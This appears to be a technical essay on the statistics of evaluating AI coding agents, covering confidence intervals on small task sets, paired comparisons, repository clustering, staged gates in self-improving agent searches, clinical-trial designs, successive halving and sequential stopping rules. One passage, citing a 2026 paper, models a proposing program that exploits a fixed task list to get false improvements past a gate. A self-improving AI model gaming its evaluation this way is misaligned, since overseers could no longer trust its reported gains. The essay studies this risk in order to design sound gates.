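The 1.96 in these margins comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Miller relies on this theorem when he recommends that evaluators report the standard error next to every score and form 95% intervals by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. The theorem applies to large samples, but agent evaluations often have few tasks.

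The method fails most visibly when an agent solves 10 of 10 tasks. The observed score is 100%, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/10) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail. An agent with a true solve rate of 75% would solve all 10 tasks in about one of every 18 runs of the set.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. To measure how often such intervals contain the true solve rate, they simulated evaluations in which that rate was known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations.

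With 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals based on a normal approximation missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They missed it more often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate the error by resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

The shortfall depends heavily on the true rate. With 10 tasks, the exact binomial probability that the normal interval contains the true rate is 89% for an agent with a true rate of 50%, but only 65% for an agent with a true rate of 90%. Coverage is lower at 90% mainly because the agent has a 35% chance of solving all 10 tasks, which produces an interval of zero width.

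Bowyer and colleagues discuss three alternatives for a single solve rate.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but does not estimate the standard error from the observed score. It includes every possible *p* for which the observed score *s* lies within 1.96 of that *p*'s own standard errors. Solving for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

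The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the solve rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as bad would have that probability. For 10 of 10, the lower end satisfies *p*<sup>10</sup> = 0.025, which gives 69%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time at any sample size, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary.

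The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every solve rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Given the results, the solve rate follows the same Beta distribution that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. An evaluator who accepts the starting assumption can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
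|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19–81% | 24–76% | 19–81% | 23–77% |
| 8 of 10 | 55–105% | 49–94% | 44–97% | 48–94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% | 72–100% |
| 30 of 50 | 46–74% | 46–72% | 45–74% | 46–72% |

In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to their nominal coverage at every sample size. The test favored the Bayesian method because the simulated solve rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with solve rates concentrated in narrower ranges. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide for small samples, a safer error than being too narrow, and the problem diminished as the samples grew.

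The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands. They also address the objection that the approximation is good enough whenever its assumptions hold. They reply that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are about as easy to compute and work no worse on large samples. This argument is convincing for small subsets. The choice of method barely matters for an agent that solves 30 of 50 tasks, but it matters a great deal for one that solves nearly all or nearly none of 10. No method gives a precise estimate from 10 tasks, and even the narrowest reasonable interval for 5 of 10 spans more than 50 percentage points.

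### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A developer often cares less about a score than about whether a new version beats the old one. A paired comparison, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, can show this with fewer tasks than two separate samples would need.

For each task, subtract agent B's result from agent A's. The difference is 1 if only A solved the task, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they had the same result. Let *q* be the disagreement rate, the share of tasks that exactly one of them solves, and let *d* be the difference between their solve rates. The average of the differences is *d*. The average of their squares is *q*, because both 1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance of one difference is the average square minus the squared average, so over *n* tasks

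Var(A − B) = (*q* − *d*²)/*n*

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks and agent B solves 25, a lead of 10 points for A. If A alone solves 7 tasks and B alone solves 2, the disagreement rate is 18% and the 95% margin on the lead is 11 points. If A alone solves 15 and B alone solves 10, the disagreement rate is 50% and the margin is 19 points, the same as if the agents had attempted different tasks. Both cases produce the same scores, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

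For results marked solved or not solved, Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If the agents were equally good, either one would be equally likely to have solved each of these tasks. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 2, in either direction, would then happen 18% of the time, so the 10-point lead could easily be luck.

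The same variance formula shows how many tasks a developer needs. By the usual standard, a difference counts as detected when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and a test has 80% power if it detects a real difference 80% of the time. This requires the true difference to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and therefore

*n* = 7.85 × (*q* − *d*²)/*d*²

With a disagreement rate of 20% and a true difference of 5 points, *n* is 7.85 × 0.1975/0.0025, or about 620 tasks. The last column of the table shows how many tasks each agent would need if the two agents attempted different tasks and the weaker one solved 50% of its tasks.

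| True difference | *q* = 10% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 30% | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 71 | 149 | 228 | 385 |
| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 934 | 1,562 |
| 3 points | 864 | 1,736 | 2,608 | 4,353 |

In most of these cases, pairing cuts the number of tasks needed by more than half, but that number is still far larger than a typical subset. With *q* at 20%, a developer would detect a real 5-point improvement about 12% of the time with 50 tasks, 36% with 200, and 71% with 500. Ten tasks are far too few, because the agents would disagree on about two of them, and McNemar's test needs six disagreements, all in favour of the same agent, to reach the usual 5% level.

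A disagreement rate of 20% is realistic for coding agents. Wang used recorded results from SWE-bench Verified to compare many pairs of systems with similar scores, and found that the variance of the paired difference was close to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for agents that solve half the tasks and 0.16 for agents that solve 80%. If the two agents were tested on separate samples of tasks, the variance of the difference would be about 2*p*(1 − *p*), so pairing roughly halves it.

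It cannot do much better as long as each agent attempts each task only once. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the agents share, but each agent's luck on a task is its own. Two identical agents with a 50% chance on some task will disagree on it half the time. Miller's formula for the required number of tasks therefore keeps the parts separate:

*n* = 7.85 × (*V* + *W*<sub>A</sub>/*K*<sub>A</sub> + *W*<sub>B</sub>/*K*<sub>B</sub>)/*d*²

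*V* is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the agents' solve probabilities. Each of the other terms is one agent's within-task variance divided by that agent's number of runs per task.

Miller's numerical example contains an error. For two models with evenly spread probabilities and a correlation of 0.5, he sets *V* to 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no randomness within a question. His assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. In a second example with 198 questions, he finds that going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8. His general point still holds, as does the earlier one about budgets, since using the same number of runs on 1,980 different questions would lower the detectable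 difference to about 4 points.

Repeats help more when the task set is fixed and the agents are closely related. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them. Without pairing or repeats, a typical comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

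A paired comparison is valid only if both agents face the same conditions, which Jarmak lists as the repository version, installed software, permitted tools, time limits and scoring. In one of her own designs the task names matched, but she had to discard the pairing because one side of the comparison altered the repository before the agent saw it.

She also describes how a lead on very few tasks can mean little. On five tasks, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. When she repeated the tasks three times with each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. One unusually low score had caused the original gap.

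The normal approximation is also a problem for paired comparisons. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it produced intervals that were too narrow for small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian version that accounts for the pairing.

### Tasks that share a source

All of these formulas assume that task results are independent, which may not be true of tasks from the same code repository. An agent that understands the structure of Django has an advantage on every Django task, so 10 Django tasks provide less information about general coding ability than 10 tasks from different projects.

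Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if tasks from one source are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. If an evaluator draws sources at random and takes *m* tasks from each, the variance grows by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The effect is large on some question-and-answer benchmarks. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

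For agents, Qiu analysed the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The typical *ρ* was only about 0.035, and much of it reflected differences in difficulty between repositories. Even a small correlation matters when *m* is large. Scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when 40 tasks were drawn at random from the whole benchmark, and 9.0 points when the 40 came from two of the 12 repositories. The two-repository samples were therefore about as precise as 26 random tasks. They also gave scores three or four points lower on average, because choosing repositories with equal probability gives small repositories more weight than they have in the benchmark.

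The Darwin Gödel Machine's first 10 tasks all come from Django. With a *ρ* of 0.035, their design effect is about 1.3, so as a sample of coding tasks in general they are equivalent to between seven and eight independent tasks. Each additional Django task adds less information than the one before, and by the same formula, tasks from a single repository can never be equivalent to more than 1/*ρ*, or about 29, tasks from different repositories.

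An evaluator cannot detect this problem from the subset alone. The usual remedy, resampling whole repositories to see how much the score changes, requires many repositories. Qiu found that this method's nominal 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Estimating *ρ* from other systems' published results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised coverage to about 94%, and results from three earlier systems were enough. Spreading the subset across repositories avoids most of the problem. Forty tasks, five from each of eight repositories, gave slightly more stable scores than 40 random tasks.

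## Theory: what a gate saves and which agents it wrongly rejects

A gate turns a score into a decision, and it can wrongly stop a good agent or pass a weak one. A developer can calculate the probability of each error before paying for any runs, using the same binomial arithmetic that gives the margins of error.

### The pass curve

Suppose an agent passes a gate if it solves at least *c* of *n* tasks. If the evaluator draws the tasks at random and the agent would solve a share *p* of all such tasks, its probability of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every passing score:

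pass(*p*) = Σ C(*n*, *x*) *p<sup>x</sup>*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *x*</sup>, for *x* from *c* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* tasks from *n*. The gate's pass curve is this formula plotted against *p*. A perfect gate's curve would be a step, with the chance of passing jumping from 0 to 1 at some solve rate.

The table gives exact values for two real gates. The DGM and Hyperagents use a 5 of 10 gate on Polyglot, and the DGM uses a 25 of 60 gate on SWE-bench together with its top-two rule.

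| True solve rate | Passes "at least 5 of 10" | Passes "at least 25 of 60" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 92.2% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 95.3% | over 99.9% |

An agent that truly solves 50% of tasks fails the 10-task gate more than a third of the time. An agent with a true rate of 38%, the score of the DGM's best Polyglot agent, has only a 32% chance of passing. The 60-task gate separates 30% agents from 50% agents much more reliably, but a 40% agent still has close to an even chance of passing. Adding tasks narrows the range of solve rates where the outcome is uncertain, but agents near the threshold will always be in that range.

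Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other.

| Solved tasks needed, out of 10 | Stops an agent at 50% | Passes an agent at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 37.7% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 62.3% | 4.7% |

No threshold on 10 tasks keeps both error rates below 20% for these two agents. With 39 tasks and a threshold of 16, both rates fall below 10%.

### When every candidate meets the same tasks

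These curves assume that each agent gets a new random draw of tasks, but the candidates in a search usually all get the same list. In the DGM, for example, every version attempts the same first 10 tasks, which Zhang and colleagues name in an appendix.

Suppose an agent can solve half of all tasks, but on the list of ten it always solves the same four and never the other six. It fails a 5-of-10 gate however often the developer repeats the test, and so does every later version with the same pattern of strengths. For such an agent, 62% is the share of possible lists it would pass, and the developer has only one list.

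Most agents also vary from run to run, and this variation is independent across agents. But in Miller's example of evenly spread success probabilities, the draw of 10 tasks alone has a standard error of about 9 points. A list that is 10 points too hard is therefore not unusual, and it lowers a 50% agent's chance of passing the gate from 62% to about 37%. A list that is 10 points too easy raises it to about 83%. Testing more candidates does not average out this error, because they all get the same list.

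A search can also exploit a fixed list of tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) models candidates with quirks that change their results on particular tasks but not their true average. The program that proposes candidates receives only the pass or fail decisions on earlier ones. If the threshold stays too far below a level that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates tried, such a program can get a false improvement promoted with a probability that approaches one. This is a worst case, which assumes that the program makes the best possible use of each decision, but a gate fixed at 40% does not rise as the search goes on.

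### What staging saves

Every candidate attempts the *n*<sub>1</sub> tasks of the first stage. It attempts the next *n*<sub>2</sub> only if it passes the first gate, and the last *n*<sub>3</sub> only if it passes both. The expected number of runs per candidate is therefore

*E* = *n*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>12</sub>*n*<sub>3</sub>

where *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of passing the first gate and *P*<sub>12</sub> the probability of passing both.

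In an invented example, 100 candidates face stages of 10, 50 and 140 tasks. If 60% pass the first gate and 10% pass both, the search takes 1,000 + 3,000 + 1,400 = 5,400 runs. Testing every candidate on all 200 tasks would take 20,000. The middle stage uses more than half of the 5,400 runs, although the last stage has almost three times as many tasks.

The saving depends heavily on how many agents are weak. In another hypothetical example, weak agents solve 30% of tasks and good ones solve 50%. The developer applies both gates from the first table, so an agent must solve at least 5 of the first 10 tasks and then at least 25 of the first 60. A weak agent has a 1.6% chance of passing both gates, and a good agent has a 59.9% chance. The second gate alone would pass 92.2% of good agents, so nearly all of the good agents that are wrongly rejected fail at the first gate.

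| Weak candidates | Runs | Saving | Good agents reaching the last stage | Weak agents reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 12,508 | 37% | 60 of 100 | none |
| 50 of 100 | 7,244 | 64% | 30 of 50 | 0.8 |
| 80 of 100 | 4,086 | 80% | 12 of 20 | 1.3 |
| 95 of 100 | 2,507 | 87% | 3 of 5 | 1.6 |

In the first row, the whole saving comes from stopping good agents by mistake. A developer who sees only the lower bill cannot tell this from a saving that comes from stopping weak agents. In the last row, the two gates stop more than 98% of weak agents, but good agents are so rare that about a third of the finalists are still weak.

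The formula measures savings in runs rather than dollars. Failed attempts often run longer than successful ones, so weak agents may cost more per task. Stopping them would then save more money than these percentages suggest.

### Scores that have passed a gate

Agents that pass a gate have, on average, been lucky on the gate's tasks, so including those tasks in the final score tends to overstate how good the agents are.

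Suppose 10 tasks form the first stage of a 50-task evaluation, with the 5-of-10 gate. An agent with a true rate of 30% passes only with a score well above its average. Across all the occasions when it passes, it averages 54.0% on the first 10 tasks and 30% on the other 40, which gives 34.8% overall. In general, if those that pass average *m* on the first stage, their expected final score is

*p* + (*n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*)(*m* − *p*)

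where *n* is the total number of tasks.

| True solve rate | First 10 tasks, if passed | All 50 tasks | Last 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.0% | 34.8% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 71.6% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The gate flatters weak agents most, because they need the most luck to pass. It also makes agents look more alike. The real gap between the first two agents is 20 points, but their final scores differ by only about 17. (Choosing the best of many candidates adds a further bias.)

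Scoring only the last 40 tasks removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. For an agent with a 30% success rate, the 95% margin of error grows from about 12.7 points with 50 ordinary tasks to 14.2 with 40.

Medical statisticians have a way to recover some of that precision, because they face the same problem in drug trials that stop early for poor results. Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, compared the available estimates. One, from Pepe and colleagues, averages the second-stage success rate over every combination of first- and second-stage results that would have passed the gate and produced the observed total. If the gate requires at least 5 of 10 and an agent finishes with 17 of 50, the plain score is 34% and this estimate is 29.1%. With 26 of 50, they are 52% and 50.1%. The calculation treats all 50 tasks as random draws, so it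 does not suit a first stage that the developer chose to be easy.

Porcher and Desseaux also show that the right correction depends on whether the estimate covers all trials or only those that continued to the second stage. Over all trials, including those that stopped early, the plain success rate is slightly too low, because a trial that begins badly stops before its rate can recover. Among trials that continued, the plain rate is too high, and an estimate that removes the first bias makes this one worse. In scenarios where the drug was ineffective and the second stage was slightly larger or smaller than planned, the plain rate was on average 3.8 points too high among trials that continued, while the estimate that was unbiased over all trials was 8.4 points too high. A developer who publishes scores only for agents that passed the gate needs the kind of correction that Pepe and colleagues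 designed for trials that continued.

### Simon's two-stage trials

Drug researchers designed gates long before anyone tested agents. A phase II cancer trial checks whether a new drug shrinks tumours in enough patients to justify a larger study. In *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989), Simon asked how to do this while giving an ineffective drug to as few patients as possible.

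The researcher first chooses a response rate too low to be of interest (*p*<sub>0</sub>) and one worth pursuing (*p*<sub>1</sub>), then limits the probabilities of accepting a drug at *p*<sub>0</sub> and of rejecting one at *p*<sub>1</sub>. Simon's program searches the possible stage sizes and cut-offs using exact binomial probabilities. It selects the design that meets both limits with the smallest expected number of patients when the drug's response rate is *p*<sub>0</sub>. Simon optimised for poor drugs on ethical grounds and because most new treatments had failed.

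To distinguish a drug with a 10% response rate from one with a 30% rate, the optimal two-stage trial treats 10 patients and stops if at most one responds. Otherwise it treats 19 more and rejects the drug if at most five of the 29 respond. This design accepts a drug with the 10% rate at most 5% of the time and rejects one with the 30% rate at most 20% of the time. If the drug's response rate is 10%, the trial stops at the first stage 74% of the time and needs 15 patients on average.

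The same first stage also stops a drug with a 30% response rate 15% of the time, which accounts for about three-quarters of this design's wrongful rejections. *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* describes this as a general weakness of the optimal design, whose first stage is as small as possible. The chance of stopping a good treatment there can therefore be undesirably high, especially when the limit on wrongful rejections is 20%.

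Simon's tables also cover rates of 30% and 50%, which are those of the two agents in the earlier example. Besides the optimal design, he lists a "minimax" design, which has the smallest maximum sample size. The comparison below leaves out the final 140-task stage.

| Gates | Good agents kept | Weak agents kept | Runs per good agent | Runs per weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10, then 25 of 60 | 59.9% | 1.6% | 41.2 | 17.5 |
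| Simon's optimal: 6 of 15, then 19 of 46 | 80.3% | 4.9% | 41.3 | 23.6 |
| Simon's minimax: 7 of 19, then 17 of 39 | at least 80% | at most 5% | 37.3 | 25.7 |

The optimal design uses about six more runs per weak agent and halves the share of good agents lost. It also sends three times as many weak agents to the next stage, which matters if that stage is expensive. Simon considers rejecting a good treatment the more serious error "from a drug discovery viewpoint", while accepting a bad one is serious because of its cost. A developer searching for one excellent agent has much the same reason to worry more about rejecting a good one.

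Some of his reasoning does not apply to agents. He kept to two stages because each pause could suspend recruitment for weeks or months, whereas a set of agent runs usually takes hours. His error rates also assume new patients for each drug, so for agents they are averages over many possible task lists. But his warning about very small first stages does apply. He notes that if patients differ a great deal, the first few may not represent the rest. The DGM's first 10 SWE-bench tasks have the same weakness because they all come from Django.

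### Successive halving and Hyperband

Simon's design judges one drug against a fixed standard. A developer with many candidates may only want the best of them, in which case comparing the candidates with each other makes more sense.

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) studied how to find the best of several options by sampling each one repeatedly on a fixed budget. Its method, successive halving, divides the budget equally among rounds. In each round, it splits that round's share equally among the remaining candidates, then drops the worse half. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied this method to choosing settings for training machine-learning models.

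With 64 agents and 1,920 runs there are six rounds of 320 runs:

| Round | Agents | New tasks each | Total tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 75 |
| 5 | 4 | 80 | 155 |
| 6 | 2 | 160 | 315 |

An equal division would give every agent 30 tasks. Successive halving drops 32 agents after only five tasks each, which frees enough tasks to give the last two agents more than 300 each.

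Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving can never do much worse than dividing the budget equally among candidates, and can do far better. In one of their examples, with *n* candidates of evenly spaced quality, the required budget grows roughly as *n*² with equal division and as 4*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* with successive halving. In an experiment with 100 classifier settings, successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster. These results concern training, where a model's loss settles towards a final value. An agent's score on random tasks settles more slowly, because its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so the size of the advantage does not carry over to agents.

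The developer still has to decide how many candidates to start with. With a fixed budget *B*, testing more candidates (*n*) leaves less testing for each (*B*/*n* on average). *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) calls this trade-off "*n* versus *B*/*n*". The right choice depends on how quickly differences between candidates become visible, which nobody knows beforehand. Hyperband therefore runs successive halving several times with different starting numbers of candidates. It usually keeps the best third or quarter in each round instead of the best half. The schedule below allows each candidate at most 81 units of resource, for example 81 tasks.

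| Version | Candidates with 1 task | With 3 | With 9 | With 27 | With 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 5 |

The last version has no gate, which protects the search if early results are misleading. Running all the versions takes about five times the work of running one. On three image-recognition problems, Hyperband found good training settings over 20 times faster than random search. The most aggressive version alone did even better on two of them, but in a smaller example it did worse than version 2.

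For agents, the most aggressive version makes little sense. One task marked solved or not solved can only split 81 agents into two groups, so the method would have to use an arbitrary rule to choose most of its 27 survivors or most of the agents it drops. Li and colleagues mention that users can limit the number of starting candidates, which would avoid this.

Successive halving has nonetheless done well on recorded agent results. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) used it to choose among 34 agent runs on 48 software tasks, where complete testing costs $5,399.89. Successive halving reached a preset standard for the quality of the chosen agent (0.80 on a measure that allows for statistical uncertainty) after spending $353.62, or 6.55% of the full cost. On GAIA it reached the same standard for $1,171.54, while random sampling of tasks had not reached it after 40% of the full cost. The selection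 methods could look up each task's cost before running it, which a developer testing a new agent cannot do.

How much a race saves depends on how close the leaders are. Ling and colleagues warn that separating close candidates may require almost the full benchmark. They also point out that a fixed-budget method shifts spending to the likely winners rather than reducing it, and may return a winner without a full score for each candidate.

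### Floor gates and competitive gates

These systems use two kinds of gates. A floor gate removes agents that do not work. A competitive gate ranks working agents against each other or against a parent and keeps the better ones.

The oldest example of a floor is Gehan's clinical trial design, which Simon describes. It usually treats 14 patients and stops only if none responds. A drug that helps 20% of patients fails this test less than 5% of the time, but a poor drug that helps 5% passes it 51% of the time. Hyperagents sets a similar floor by requiring at least 1 success in 10. Even an agent with a true success rate of 20% passes it 89% of the time.

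A floor can save many runs when many candidates are broken. In the DGM search, 51% of new agents could still edit code. At that rate, a developer who tests 100 agents on 10 tasks and runs only the working ones on another 190 needs about 10,700 runs instead of 20,000, without ranking the working agents. In two simpler versions of the search that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison, only 32.5% could edit code, which would reduce the total to about 7,200 runs.

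Even a floor of one success in 10 tasks is too strict for a hard benchmark. A working agent that solves 5% of tasks would fail it 60% of the time. Checking directly that the agent works avoids this problem. *HarnessBank* (2026), a system that evolves scaffolds, first checks that the test environment functioned, and then that the new part of the scaffold was active during the test. Each change sends a signal when it runs, so the system can distinguish a useless change from one that never took effect.

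A competitive gate adjusts for hard tasks, on which a fixed threshold might reject every agent. But a gate that keeps a set share of candidates will pass the best agents in a weak group and drop good agents from a strong one.

With few tasks, the ranking is also coarse. If agents with true rates of 50% and 30% each attempt 10 random tasks, the better one scores higher 76% of the time, they tie 12% of the time, and the weaker one scores higher 12% of the time. If 100 agents all have a true rate of 40% and the gate keeps 20, on average about 17 will solve six or more tasks and another 20 will solve exactly five. The remaining three places must then be filled from the agents tied at five, using something other than their scores.

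Several recent systems combine the two kinds of gate or soften the competitive one.

- In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), one comparison method runs each candidate on 20% of the tasks and gives the rest only to those that meet a top-quarter threshold. If exactly a quarter do, the search needs 40% of the runs of full testing.
- *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) drops a fixed number of new scaffolds at each stage but never the parent. All survivors have results on the same tasks, so the developer can always check whether the leading candidate beats the version it came from.
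- HarnessBank follows its two floor checks with a test for a significant improvement over the parent on the same tasks. On a small subset, such a test will reject most modest improvements.

*Cortex* (2026) tested its gates on 29 skills and rules (written instructions for a coding agent) whose effects were already known. Four were helpful, five were harmful, and the other 20 were placebos. The gates kept two of the helpful changes, one fewer than the target, and none of the harmful changes or placebos. In the first round, 10 changes appeared to improve the agent even though it had never opened them. In nine of those cases, the apparent gain came from a single run on a single task.

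The choice of tasks limited these gates as much as the number of tasks did. The first round used tasks the agent had been failing, but a harmful rule does visible damage only on tasks the agent would otherwise solve. The gates therefore gave inconclusive results for three of the five harmful changes. The two helpful changes they lost were skills the agent never opened in the first round, so those skills had no chance to help.

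A gate that keeps too few candidates can drop the eventual winner even when its ranking is good. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) followed small language models through training runs of 10 minutes, 60 minutes and 12 hours. The configuration that became the reference for the 12-hour runs did not have the best average at 10 minutes, and a rule that kept only the early leader might have dropped it. Another configuration, which used fewer resources, did well enough at 10 minutes to continue but missed its target at 12 hours. A model's early training results can be a biased guide to its later ones, a problem that random task subsets do not have. For both training runs and task subsets, the remedy is to let several candidates through the early gates and choose among them when the evidence is better.

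## Theory: stopping rules that keep their error guarantees

The margins of error and significance tests described so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of tasks in advance. In staged testing, that number depends on the results, and each time the evaluator checks them is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose two agents are equally good, and a developer compares them on the same 200 tasks. After every 40 tasks, the developer runs an ordinary 5% test on all the results so far and declares a winner as soon as one test is significant. The chance of wrongly declaring a winner is about 14%. It would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%, if the five tests used separate tasks, but it is lower because each test includes the earlier tasks.

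The classic source on this problem is *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), in which Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly the error grows. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for a normally distributed measurement and equally spaced looks:

| Looks at the 5% level | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
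| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as the looks continue, so a developer who never stops testing will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical agents. Yes-or-no results behave similarly. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, four looks raised the false-alarm rate above 11%.

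### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Pocock's remedy makes every test stricter. With five looks, testing at the 1.58% level each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With ten looks, the level is 1.06%.

Pocock illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. This difference would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, but it does not reach the required 1.58% level, so he considers it interesting but inconclusive.

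O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. In a paired comparison of agents, the difference between the two boundaries is easy to see. Let the lead be the number of tasks that only agent A solved minus the number that only B solved. If the agents are equally good, the lead's standard error is the square root of the number of tasks on which they disagreed. Pocock's boundary for five looks requires a lead of 2.41 standard errors each time. O'Brien and Fleming's requires the same lead, counted in tasks, at every look. With a disagreement rate of 20%, the rules require these leads:

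| Tasks so far | Disagreements | Ordinary 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| 80 | 16 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 120 | 24 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| 160 | 32 | 11.1 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| 200 | 40 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 12.9 |

Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, neither agent can be declared better at the first look, because that requires a lead of 13 tasks and the agents disagree on only eight. Being this strict early allows the final test to be barely stricter than an ordinary one. Pocock's rule stops sooner when one agent is much better, but an evaluation that reaches task 200 requires a lead about three tasks larger than an ordinary test would.

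With five looks at the data, Pocock's design needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a single test would to keep the same power, while O'Brien and Fleming's needs one about 3% larger. A kidney-treatment trial in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* used the O'Brien–Fleming design for three analyses, which raised the required number of patients from 546 to 560.

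Pocock's method requires the researcher to choose the number of looks beforehand. A developer who adds a sixth look because the fifth result was close to the threshold no longer has a 5% error guarantee. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, the statistician Klim McPherson made the same point in 1974 and wanted trial protocols to specify the timing of the looks as well.

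### Wald's test of two hypotheses

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War, allows a decision after each result. It needs two specific hypotheses. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, uses it to test whether an agent still passes 90% of its tests or has dropped to 80%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop.

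The developer keeps a running ratio, which starts at 1, and after each run multiplies it by the probability of that result at an 80% success rate divided by its probability at a 90% success rate. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. The developer concludes that the agent has become worse if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, and that it has not if the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Five failures in a row from the start would be enough for the first conclusion, and 20 successes in a row for the second.

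*AgentAssay* calculates that a fixed-size test would need 109 runs, and that Wald's sequential test would need an average of 52 if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it is worse. The figure of 34 is too low. Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 runs in both cases, which is still about half as many as the fixed-size test needs. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average than Wald's when either of the two hypotheses is true.

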